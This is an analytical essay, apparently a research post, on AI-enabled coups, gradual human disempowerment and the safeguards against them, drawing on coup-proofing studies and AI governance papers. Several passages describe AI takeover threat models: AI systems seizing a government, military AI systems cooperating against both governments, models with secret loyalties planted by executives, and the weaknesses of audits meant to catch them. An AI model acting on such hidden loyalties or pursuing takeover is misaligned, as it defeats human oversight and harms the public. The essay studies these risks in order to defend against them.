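*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because they can't function without them. Governments depend on people for the following work.

| Task | How people can withhold cooperation | What automation could change |
|---|---|---|
| Raising revenue | Strike, hide income or refuse to pay | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages |
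| Administration and law | Delay, ignore or reinterpret orders | AI systems draft, interpret and apply the rules |
| Policing and defence | Refuse to fire, or let others overthrow the ruler | Machines watch the population and use force |

Suppose a government needs 100 units of revenue a year and gets 90 from taxes on people's work and 10 from oil. A strike that halves people's earnings leaves it with 55. If AI companies instead paid 80 and taxes on people's work brought in only 10, the same strike would leave it with 95.

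Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. A rentier state can pay its army and elites without taxing everyone else, so it has less reason to give citizens a say. The comparison is useful, but the head of an AI company, unlike an oil field, might refuse to pay or might demand power in return. Unless the ruler controlled the AI companies himself, he would depend on a few company leaders instead of on taxpayers.

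Policing is probably the hardest of these tasks to do without people. After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed cameras that used AI to find women who broke its dress code. Millions of people still joined protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Cameras could identify protesters, but the government survived because its forces and foreign militias were willing to fire on the crowds. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

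China's government enforced its pandemic lockdowns with a phone-based health code that determined who could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to keep them from travelling to a protest. But after protests broke out in several cities that November, the government lifted most of its restrictions within weeks. The economy was also under strain, so the protests may not have been the main reason. Still, a government that could track almost everyone decided it was not worth continuing to enforce restrictions that so many people had turned against.

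If machines could both watch and police people, a ruler could keep enforcing such a rule for much longer. He would still depend on the engineers who maintain the machines. But strikes and mass protests, which have brought down many governments, would no longer threaten him in the same way.

### How people could lose control without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence over governments even if nobody tried to seize power. Companies would replace workers with AI because it was cheaper, and governments would replace officials and soldiers to save money and keep up with rival states. Each decision might be lawful and sensible on its own, but together they would remove the reasons governments and markets now give people what they want.

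Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, so businesses make what people want to buy. About 60 percent of national income goes to workers, so people can buy these things mostly because businesses need their work. If AI did the work, wages would shrink and businesses would have less reason to serve ordinary customers. Governments could redistribute the profits, but they would also have less need for ordinary people's taxes, labour and military service.

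People might still vote, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until neither voters nor politicians decided much. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs.

In this account, nobody tries to seize power, so nobody crosses an attempt threshold, but the holding threshold still falls for whoever is in office. After twenty years of automation, there could be hardly anyone able to remove a president who took power lawfully. There would be no night when soldiers had to choose a side, so people would have no obvious moment to refuse.

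Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice this happening and still fail to stop it, because the pressures reinforce one another. For example, people might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of that money to influence the state.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks this answer considers only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or rights organise, and their resistance can slow a technology down or change its direction. They may also act on a prediction before it comes true, as customers do when they rush to withdraw money from a bank they expect to fail. Jedlička therefore expects serious social conflict well before AI systems run everything.

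This is a good reason to doubt that people would give up their influence without a struggle. But Jedlička doesn't show that they would win, and their chances would depend on when the struggle happened. Workers can force a government to negotiate by striking while it still needs them for 90 percent of its revenue, but probably not once that share has fallen to 10 percent. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) points out that activists can also use AI to organise and to expose corruption. However, exposing a ruler is most useful while voters, courts or soldiers can still remove him.

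### What a captured state brings

A group that has seized a powerful state and can hold it controls that state's army, economy, intelligence agencies and AI companies, which is far more than any private group could build. It may also keep some of the state's alliances, although allies that joined to defend a democracy might close the state's bases on their territory or stop sharing intelligence.

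An AI system that seized one government would still be far from running the world. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no single institution makes all the important decisions, so there might be "a long path" from taking one government to controlling the future. The profile also describes a hypothetical scenario in which the American economy triples while other countries stagnate. If the United States began with a quarter of world output, it would then have half. Its rulers would have enormous influence, but the other countries together would still be as rich.

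AI systems that had seized one government could gain more power over the rest of the world if that country's economy grew fast enough. If the country began with a quarter of world output and grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 5 percent, its share would reach 80 percent in about 12 years. If its economy instead doubled every year, that would take about four years. Other countries could use that time to copy its technology, form a coalition or attack.

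*AGI and World Government*, by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes a much quicker route. The first project to build AI with human-level general abilities would decide whom that AI ultimately obeys, by default the project's own board. If the AI then rapidly improved itself into a superintelligence, far better than people at nearly everything, the board could become a world government in practice. A group that controlled the project's home government could take the board's place.

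This route depends on AI causing a sudden leap in military power. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or see what was coming and intervene. Rival AI is therefore one of the main limits on what a captured state could do. That limit is unreliable if the rival systems have aims of their own. Cotra warns that the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments.

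### Nuclear retaliation

Even a large lead in AI may not be enough against a country with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage, perhaps in drones or cyberweapons, that lets a state defeat its rivals in a non-nuclear conflict but leaves them able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent retaliation, perhaps by locating every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down nearly any missile.

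This would require almost perfect reliability. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, and each has the same independent chance of getting through. For a 90 percent chance that none of them lands, the attacker must have about a 99.95 percent chance of stopping each one. At 99 percent, two would land on average. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to risk a major city to do so.

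Deterrence depends on what the attacker cares about. A dictator with a deep bunker might accept losing two cities when a democratic president would not. An AI system with copies in many countries might care even less about losing them. Nuclear weapons that could destroy much of the captured state might therefore still fail to deter these attackers.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Other states may act before they know whether their nuclear weapons still work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give a rival a strategic monopoly. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other.

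States would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If that failed, they might turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could interfere during construction. No state would bid for dominance, because each would know that doing so would provoke an attack.

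It is less certain that rivals would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American plans to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. These examples show that a threatened state will consider an attack, but the United States carried out neither, and both rivals became nuclear powers. States have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme, as when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's enrichment equipment, but that attack only delayed the programme.

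Rivals also need time to respond. They can watch a new data centre for years while it is being built, but a coup may be over in a night. If plotters seized a state that already had a large lead, foreign governments would have to decide within days or weeks whether to attack a nuclear power whose new rulers they hardly knew.

Katzke and Futerman, writing a few months before Hendrycks and colleagues, also expected rivals to attack a project that threatened them, but they saw this mainly as a way a great-power war could start. A rival might gamble that a limited strike on data centres would not lead to a nuclear exchange, and be wrong. They add that a state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would gain as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. This would make a coup at home much easier, so the coup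 could come after world dominance instead of before it.

They conclude that states should agree not to race and should verify that nobody does. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back then yields 10q on average, and racing yields 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, so a state needs only a little trust that the other will hold back.

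The result depends on the value of racing alone. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, q would have to be above one half. If it got 12, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, and trust wouldn't help. Katzke and Futerman think the value is low, because even a winner risks war, loss of control of its AI and the end of its own democracy.

That may be true for a country but not for the person who runs it. A president who wants to become a dictator doesn't count the end of democracy as a loss, and might value sole control of the world far above peaceful coexistence. The agreement Katzke and Futerman recommend is therefore weakest against a leader who would stage a coup. Sabotage doesn't depend on the leader's goodwill, but it has to work in time.

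### Small forces that conquered large empires

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century suggest that a small force can sometimes take over a large part of the world without first becoming stronger than everyone in it. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo presented Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as precedents for an AI takeover. He argued that their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly better, and that they had only a tiny fraction of the world's resources.

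| | Cortés in Mexico, from 1519 | Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Afonso in the Indian Ocean, from 1507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial force | About 500 men | 168 men | Usually one or two thousand men |
| Captured ruler | Moctezuma, whose people then drove the Spanish out | Atahualpa, whose capture paralysed his army | None |
| Local allies | Tens of thousands of soldiers | A rival Inca faction and subject peoples | Some at Goa and Malacca |
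| Disease | Smallpox killed the next emperor and many defenders | An epidemic may have set off the civil war before Pizarro came | No advantage |
| Technology | Steel, horses, guns | Steel, horses, guns | Ships with heavy cannon |
| Result | Capital fell in 1521 | Last Inca stronghold fell in 1572 | Key ports, but little territory inland |

Pizarro's victory most resembles a coup. He captured the emperor Atahualpa at their first meeting, and for months Atahualpa's subjects obeyed the orders he gave as a prisoner. The Inca state was highly centralised, so whoever held the emperor could use the government beneath him. But holding Peru was much harder. Manco Inca, whom Pizarro later put on the throne, rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cusco, and his successors held out in the mountains for decades.

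Capturing the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, helped Cortés less. Moctezuma died in June 1520 as the Spanish lost control of the capital, and they fled with heavy losses. When the Spanish besieged the city the next year, they numbered fewer than a thousand, and most of the besiegers were Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs.

Historians dispute the story that a few hundred Europeans defeated an empire. Matthew Restall argues that it leaves out the local allies, who did most of the fighting and had their own reasons for it. He also doubts that Cortés governed through a captive Moctezuma for months, since most accounts come from Spaniards who wanted their king to believe that the empire was already his. Camilla Townsend gives more weight to technology and rejects the old tale that the Aztecs took the Spanish for gods.

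Smallpox weakened the Aztecs when Cortés was close to defeat, and he might have failed without it. An AI would not necessarily have an equivalent. Afonso's example suggests that disease isn't essential, because he took Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men, and the people he fought were no more vulnerable to disease than his own men. But he gained chokepoints on the sea routes rather than an empire on land, and he failed to take Aden and Calicut.

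All three also succeeded, and Kokotajlo chose them for that reason. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. A fair estimate of a small force's chances would have to include failed expeditions like his.

The conquistadors defeated the Aztecs by joining wars that were already under way and giving one side a reason to think it could win. They weren't overwhelming on their own, and at one point had to flee the capital. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless compare the power of a country that alone had superintelligence with the conquistadors' crushing superiority over the Aztecs. An AI system, or a captured state, could try what the conquistadors did by arming one side in a regional conflict.

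An AI system would have a harder time than the Spanish conquerors in other ways. No modern ruler commands the whole world, so nobody could paralyse it by capturing one person. Governments today also know a lot about one another and about AI, whereas the Incas had never seen horses before the Spanish arrived. The conquests are good evidence that local allies can make up for small numbers, but only weak evidence about how often this would work against states that expect it.

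### How likely is control by a few people?

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend, so it leaves out AI takeover altogether.

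Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

Past coups give some support to this ranking. A head of government already commands the army and doesn't have to seize an office. An autocrat may not need a coup, since he has already shown he can hold power at home, and only foreign states stand in his way. A democratic leader still has to overcome the kind of resistance that defeated President Yoon in South Korea, which may be why the AI company's help matters.

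The numbers rest almost entirely on judgement. nonplus describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model that takes more detailed gut estimates as its inputs, and gives wide ranges. Such a model can keep someone's guesses consistent, but its results can't be more accurate than the guesses that go into it. If a route has three steps, each with a 50 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole route has a 12.5 percent chance. At 60 percent per step the total is about 22 percent, and at 40 percent it is about 6 percent. Two reasonable people who chose 40 and 60 percent for each step would therefore get results that differ by a factor of more than three.

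Other forecasters differ by more than that. Members of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, put the chance that a company's chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming no AI takeover. The 8 percent figure is within this range, but the questions aren't identical, and the AI Futures Project's estimates would be higher if they included a small group seizing power together. *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, by the 80,000 Hours profile's author, says that some people mostly fear a company leader and others a head of state, and that nobody should read the profile as a consensus view.

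The 23 percent also depends on assumptions that may be false, so it isn't the chance that this will happen. If superintelligence had an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and people then had a 70 percent chance of making it reliably obedient, these routes would contribute about 13 percentage points (0.8 × 0.7 × 23) to the overall chance. A lower chance of obedience would reduce this figure but probably raise the chance of an AI takeover.

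## How institutions can be hardened, and at what cost

Rulers who fear their own armies often divide armed force among organisations with separate chains of command, so that none can seize power alone. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. A president might set up a guard, a militarised police force or a secret police that takes no orders from the generals. Counterbalancing is the best-studied protection against coups. It seems to help rulers survive, but it may also provoke coups. Nobody can yet study protections against AI-enabled coups in the same way, because no such coup has happened.

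### Whether counterbalancing works

In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) describes using more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced their armies with other security forces. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and the risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force.

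De Bruin also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed, to find out why rival forces matter. They could make a coup harder to plan, because the heads of separate forces rarely meet, or they could resist it once it began. According to The Strategy Bridge's review of her book, resistance mattered much more. A presidential guard has good reason to resist, because new rulers may well disband it. In Kenya in 1982, for example, rebels from the air force seized the radio station, but a paramilitary police force outside the army's command helped to crush them.

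Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found almost the reverse in data for 1975 to 1999. Dividing the armed forces made attempts less likely until there were about two equally strong organisations, and dividing them further made attempts more likely again. They expected the same pattern in whether coups succeeded but did not find solid support for it.

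Having too many forces could plausibly be as bad for preventing a coup as having only one. With two equal forces, plotters in one know that the other can stop them, but with six, they may have to defeat only the one nearest the palace while the rest wait to see who wins. In Uganda in 1971, most of the army did not support Idi Amin's coup, but President Obote had divided his forces so thoroughly that they never combined to stop it.

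*Coup-proofing* (Jin 2024) combined 16 indicators into one score for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. The indicators include rival forces, purges, cuts in military spending, and civilians in charge of ministries such as defence and the interior. Scores ran from about −1.8 to 1.9. A country that scored one point higher had about 35 percent lower odds of a coup attempt in a given year and about 36 percent lower odds of a successful one. Since both fell by about the same proportion, attempts were probably about as likely to succeed at higher scores as at lower ones. When Jin accounted for income and democracy, only the effect on attempts remained clear.

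| Study | What it measured | Effect on attempts | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Rival forces in 110 countries over fifty years | No fewer, and more in the year after a ruler creates a new force | Attempts succeed less often |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Division of the armed forces, 1975–1999 | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | No clear effect |
| Jin | 16 indicators in 76 countries, 1965–2005 | Fewer | Fewer successful coups a year, but unclear after accounting for income and democracy |

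The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A reviewer for PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, asked how De Bruin's results on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing. Until someone checks, the size of counterbalancing's benefit is uncertain.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated coup-proofing extended rulers' time in office. But the general risk of a coup stayed high, even for rulers who had held power for many years.

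### How protection can provoke a coup

The condition for when an attempt is worthwhile can explain how counterbalancing might lead to more failed attempts. The colonel in the earlier example rates his present career at 60 out of 100, so he waits while his chance of winning is only 50 percent. The president then creates a rival force and gives it part of the army's budget. The colonel's chance of winning falls to 40 percent, but he now expects to lose his command, so waiting is worth only 30 to him. He now needs only a 30 percent chance, so he attempts a coup that will probably fail.

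A ruler may gain very little from a new force that makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but more frequent. Suppose he faces a 4 percent chance of an attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed. If the new force raises the chance of an attempt to 6 percent and lowers the success rate to one in three, his yearly risk of losing power is still 2 percent.

De Bruin can't rule out the alternative explanation that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. The type of force also seems to matter. In her data, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no clear effect. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba built up paramilitary police and stayed in power. Nkrumah created a presidential guard in Ghana and Keita created a militia in Mali, and both fell to coups.

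Sometimes the favoured force stages the coup. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) describes how West African governments, often with American support, built up elite units to fight jihadist groups while the rest of the army and the defence ministry stayed weak. Special forces then took power in Guinea in 2021, and members of Benin's special forces attempted the coup of December 2025. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes recommend keeping such units but spending more on civilian oversight, fair promotion and discipline across the whole army.

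A divided army may also fight badly. Pilster and Böhmelt argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011) that coup-proofing weakens soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder for units to work together. Choulis and colleagues cite this study as evidence that counterbalancing makes armies less effective. Powell finds in *Trading coups for civil war* (2014) that states with more counterweights are significantly more prone to civil conflict. He suggests that some leaders don't mind, because a distant insurgency threatens them less than their own officers do.

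Rival forces can also turn a coup into a war. A coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 was bloodless, but another in 1965 led to a civil war. De Bruin finds that coups seldom escalate to civil war, but are more likely to when an armed counterweight exists.

### What this evidence means for AI

De Bruin studied traditional military coups, not self-coups, in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. Her results are therefore only indirect evidence about a rich democracy whose president commands automated forces. Still, they suggest that a second AI supplier or a separate automated force protects a government only if it can and will resist a coup. A force whose machines stay in their hangars until the president gives an order won't help a parliament that the president is trying to close.

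The risk that De Bruin found after a ruler creates a new force suggests that timing matters for AI too. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also treats timing as essential to successful coup-proofing. Suppose the head of a leading AI company could seize power now, and parliament passes a law that will force him to share his systems in a year. The law gives him a reason to act before it takes effect, because waiting would weaken his position. If parliament passes the same law before anyone could use AI to seize power, he has no opportunity to act first. *AI-enabled coups* similarly concludes that safeguards must be in place by the time AI systems could meaningfully help with a coup.

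Each of the following safeguards would increase the control that a plotter needs.

| Safeguard | Threshold it mainly raises | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | Success | Capturing one supplier brings a plotter fewer machines |
| Systems that follow law and office | Attempt and success | A leader can't count on machines to carry out unlawful orders |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Attempt | A plotter risks exposure before he is ready |
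| Human consent for the use of force | Success | People can again refuse |
| Procedures that work without AI | Success and holding | Institutions can resist or govern without a captured system |
| Wide access to the best systems | Success | A plotter's opponents have similar tools |

### Several independent suppliers

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects to develop their systems, so that a secret loyalty in one project's AI does not spread to every weapon. In the earlier example, AI systems held 30 percent of the influence over a coup, and officers had as much to gain as to lose. Plotters who controlled all of the AI systems could topple a government with a strength of up to 0.65. If three suppliers each provided a third of the AI systems' influence and the plotters captured one supplier, they would control 0.1 and the government would keep 0.2.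 The plotters could then topple a government with a strength of only up to 0.45 (0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5).

Using more suppliers also raises the chance that at least one is disloyal. If each of three suppliers has an independent 10 percent chance of having a secret loyalty, the chance that all are disloyal is 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one is disloyal is 27 percent. Dividing the work therefore helps if a plotter needs most of the machines, but not if any one supplier could do enough damage alone. For example, if three companies each held a key that could open every armoury, the government would be less safe than if only one company did. Requiring two of the keys at once would be safer.

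Using AI systems from different companies would cost armies money and make coordination harder. The systems may not work together easily, much as units in a divided army don't.

### Systems that follow law and office

In her post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a law requiring AI companies to train their models to obey the law and not the company. The companies would also need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. *AI-enabled coups* proposes similar rules for companies and extends them to governments. Government AI systems should not serve a political party's interests, and no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. The rules would appear in contracts and in model specs, the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave.

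AI systems that would refuse to help with a self-coup would leave a president with less automated support to count on. If he expected them to refuse, he might not attempt one.

A law-abiding AI system would have difficulty deciding what is lawful while a coup is under way. When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, it would have had to judge whether an order to keep lawmakers out of the National Assembly building was legal, while the president said it was and the Assembly's members said it wasn't. Once the Assembly had voted to end martial law, the system could have followed a clear rule. Davidson and his co-authors say in *AI-enabled coups* that they don't know how AI systems should interpret the law when the two sides contradict each other. They also point out that some steps towards a coup may be legal, including building a secret loyalty into a model, so the rules have to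 forbid these separately.

An AI system that follows the law also does not protect against a leader who can change the law. If a frightened parliament grants a leader emergency powers, as France's did in 1958 for its new prime minister, de Gaulle, the system will obey him because his orders are now lawful.

### Audits for secret loyalties

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that auditors examine a model, its training data and its training code. Companies should also record how staff use AI systems internally and check the records for attempts at tampering. Security has to protect against senior executives as well as outsiders, because an executive is the person most likely to build a hidden loyalty into a model.

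Repeated audits could make a plan that runs through several generations of models very risky. If each audit has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, four independent audits have a 76 percent chance of finding it at least once. But if the first audit misses the loyalty because nobody knows how to look for it, the next three will probably miss it too. Davidson and his co-authors expect detection to be hardest when the company's technology is far ahead of the auditors'.

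Audits also need people who can act on the findings. Cotra would have a third party verify that companies comply with her proposals. If a company's auditors report only to its chief executive, they will be no use against a loyalty he planted in the company's AI himself.

### Human consent and working without AI

*AI-enabled coups* proposes two ways to divide command over military AI. Orders could pass through several officials, as in an ordinary army, or they could need approval from several senior officials, with judges perhaps able to veto them. Automation removes chances for people to refuse an order, and either arrangement would restore some of them. At least some of the officials should not owe their jobs to the president, who could otherwise replace those who object.

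If officers have nine times as much to lose from a coup as to gain, and plotters control an automated share of 30 percent, the plotters can topple a government with a strength of up to 0.37. If the machines can't act without an officer's consent, the automated share is effectively zero and the limit falls to 0.10. If the machines were loyal to the government, requiring consent would weaken it slightly, raising the limit from 0.07 to 0.10. This increase of 0.03 is small compared with the reduction of 0.27 when plotters control the machines. When officers have as much to gain as to lose, the government gives up as much protection in one case as it gains in the other, so the argument for requiring consent is strongest where fear of punishment already keeps most officers loyal.

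The main drawback of requiring human approval is that it slows an army down, so the army may lose to one that doesn't wait. A government could reduce this problem by requiring approval only for the use of force inside its own country, since plotters would need the machines there.

Institutions also need a way to work when they can't trust their AI systems. Officers could telephone commanders they know, and a ministry could keep enough trained staff to pay salaries and respond to courts without AI. The plan may fail if the staff never practise, so the government would have to pay people to regularly do slowly what AI already does well. In return, a plotter who controls the AI supplier can't stop the government from working, and a new ruler still needs the cooperation of people who can refuse.

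Procedures that let officials work without AI could also help a usurper who holds the ministries. If a foreign AI company cut off an illegal regime, as Anthropic cut off its customers in June 2026, those officials might keep the regime running.

### Wide access to the best systems

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company could keep a far better model to itself. *AI-enabled coups* also recommends sharing general-purpose abilities, such as strategic planning, with the public. If that is too dangerous, it recommends giving access to many people inside the company, its auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches of government.

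An AI model that helps a parliament find weaknesses in its network also helps a criminal hack it. Davidson and his co-authors therefore propose using powerful hacking systems to strengthen the security of AI companies, governments and essential services before releasing those systems widely.

The power an institution gets from an AI model depends partly on how many copies it can run. A company that can run a million copies has far more labour than a parliamentary committee that can afford a hundred copies of the same model. To be a serious check on the company, the committee would need guaranteed computing power as well as permission to use the model.

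### Whether a leader could remove these safeguards

A president or chief executive who wanted to seize power would have good reason to weaken the safeguards first. Davidson and his co-authors expect some to survive because no single person can remove them. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service, for instance, and other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. They may be too optimistic about contracts. The order that led Anthropic to shut off two models in June 2026 showed how much pressure a government can put on a supplier.

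Their other argument is more convincing. Many people who might seize power are opportunists who would consider it only if they had an easy chance. In their example, a leader asks an unrestricted AI system how to achieve his aims and learns that the best way is to take power. Without access to it, he might never have considered a coup. If so, even a safeguard that a determined leader could remove would prevent some attempts.

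### Preparing people to expect failure

Since coups depend on what people expect, a government can also prepare ways to show that a seizure is failing, as the king's broadcast did in Spain in 1981. A country could give its parliament, highest court and regional governments each a way to address the public that neither the president nor any one company can switch off. Officers would need to know about these channels beforehand and be able to tell a real announcement from a forgery.

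AI advisers could make institutions harder to protect from a coup. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, most of an army uses the same AI system for strategic advice because it is better than the others. Plotters hack it and have it tell every officer at once that the coup has broad military support and is already settled. An officer who checks with a colleague finds that the colleague has heard the same thing. If the army, police and parliament used different advisers, people would at least see from the conflicting advice that something was wrong.

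Rules that void certain orders in advance could also help, as South Korea's rule on lifting martial law did. A broader rule might void any order to detain legislators or close a court, whoever gives it. Every officer would know his colleagues had been taught the same rule, so he would be less likely to expect them to obey. The rule could also raise the penalty for joining a failed coup. If officers gain 1 by joining a successful coup, lose 1 by staying out of one and lose 2 by joining a failed one, the limit from Capozza's formula is 0.5. Doubling the loss from joining a failed coup lowers the limit to 0.33.

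Rules about which orders officers may refuse have to be few and clear. If officers can refuse any order they think unlawful, a government may struggle to use its army at all. Severe penalties can also lead plotters to keep fighting once a coup has begun, because surrender would not spare them.

### Why a ruler might want a free press

*Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, by Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, shows that a free press can protect a ruler from his own officers, even though rulers often censor news to prevent protests. In the paper's model, the ruler is either good or bad for citizens, and at first nobody knows which. He chooses how free the press is, meaning how likely it is to reveal which type he is. An officer then decides whether to overthrow him, and after that citizens decide whether to protest against whoever is in power.

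A protest succeeds if more than a share θ of citizens join it. When all citizens face nearly the same cost of protesting, c, this happens if

c < (1 − θ)V

where V is what a protester expects to gain from a change of ruler. Suppose that θ is 0.5, that c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that V is 0.8 when citizens know that a protest would bring them the better ruler. Such a protest succeeds 40 percent of the time. Suppose also that the ruler is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the officer rates ruling at 10, his present post at 7 and losing everything at 0. The ruler's chance of staying in power is then as follows.

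| | No officer can stage a coup | An officer can stage a coup |
|---|---|---|
| The press reveals nothing | 100% | 0% |
| The press reveals the truth | 80% | 50% |

If the press reveals nothing, citizens have no reason to prefer either the ruler or the officer, so they never protest. The ruler is safe from them, but the officer overthrows him because nobody resists. If the press reveals the truth, the officer leaves a good ruler alone because citizens would reverse the coup 40 percent of the time. A coup would then be worth only 6 to the officer, less than the 7 he already has. He still overthrows a bad ruler, whom nobody would defend.

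The ruler needs an even freer press if the officer knows more about him than citizens do. A coup then looks like evidence that the ruler was bad, which makes citizens less willing to defend him.

Boleslavsky and colleagues contrast two Soviet coups. In 1964 the public didn't learn that Khrushchev had fallen until his successors were in control. In 1991 a partly free press helped people organise protests the same evening, and the coup failed. The contrast fits their model but doesn't test it, because the 1991 plotters were also divided and unsure of their troops.

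If the model is right, obedient machines would remove one of a ruler's reasons to tolerate a free press. In the table, a ruler who no longer fears his officers moves from the right-hand column to the left-hand one, where censorship is safer for him. Laws that protect the press would then matter more, because the ruler would have less reason to protect it himself.

### Safeguards that exist now

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

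These assessors make it riskier for a chief executive to build a secret loyalty into a model, so they probably raise the attempt threshold. But the evidence might lie in training data or code that the company considers confidential, and an assessor might then be able to say that something was wrong but not show what it was. Even a week's delay would be longer than most coups take. And unlike bank examiners, the assessors have no legal power to act on what they find.

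Three American states have gone further and made some duties compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report such incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

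Protecting whistleblowers may do the most to prevent a coup. In the earlier example of a plot with 50 recruits, raising each person's chance of informing from 2 to 5 percent would cut the plot's chance of staying secret from 36 to 8 percent. The deadlines for reporting are less useful, since a coup can be over in one night. New York's fine for a first violation, up to $1 million, is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company the law covers, and someone about to take over the government would not expect to pay it.

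The assessors and the state laws deal mainly with the companies that build frontier models. They can reveal that a company is gaining a dangerous lead, but they don't ensure that a government could replace its models in time. They also leave most of the other chokepoints uncovered:

- the login and security services that many institutions share
- the systems that authenticate orders
- the chatbots and broadcasters through which people would learn about a coup
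- the army's own automated forces

The last gap is probably the most serious, because most of the risk in nonplus's estimates came from heads of government. The laws apply to AI developers but not to a president, and they don't specify who must approve a machine's use of force.

### Safeguards that work against each other

Keeping several AI companies equally capable would stop any one of them from dominating, but it could also make AI takeover more likely. Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence that a tighter race leaves companies less time to make their systems safe. A company with a six-month lead could spend four months checking a new model for hidden aims and still be ahead, but with a one-month lead, the same checks would put it three months behind.

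Governments could avoid some of this conflict by accepting a second supplier whose models are less advanced. Such a model may be good enough to keep a ministry or hospital running if the main supplier fails, but it would not be good enough to defend the state against the leading company's AI.

A single national AI project would end the race within a country and let inspectors concentrate on one place, but whoever captured it would control the country's whole AI effort. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone tries to plant a secret loyalty in any given project. If inspectors divided among five independent projects catch 60 percent of these attempts, the chance that at least one loyalty gets through is about 18 percent. If they catch 90 percent at a single project, the chance falls to 1 percent, but that one loyalty would reach every institution that uses the project's systems. With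 five projects, the chance that a loyalty gets through in all of them is about one in ten million.

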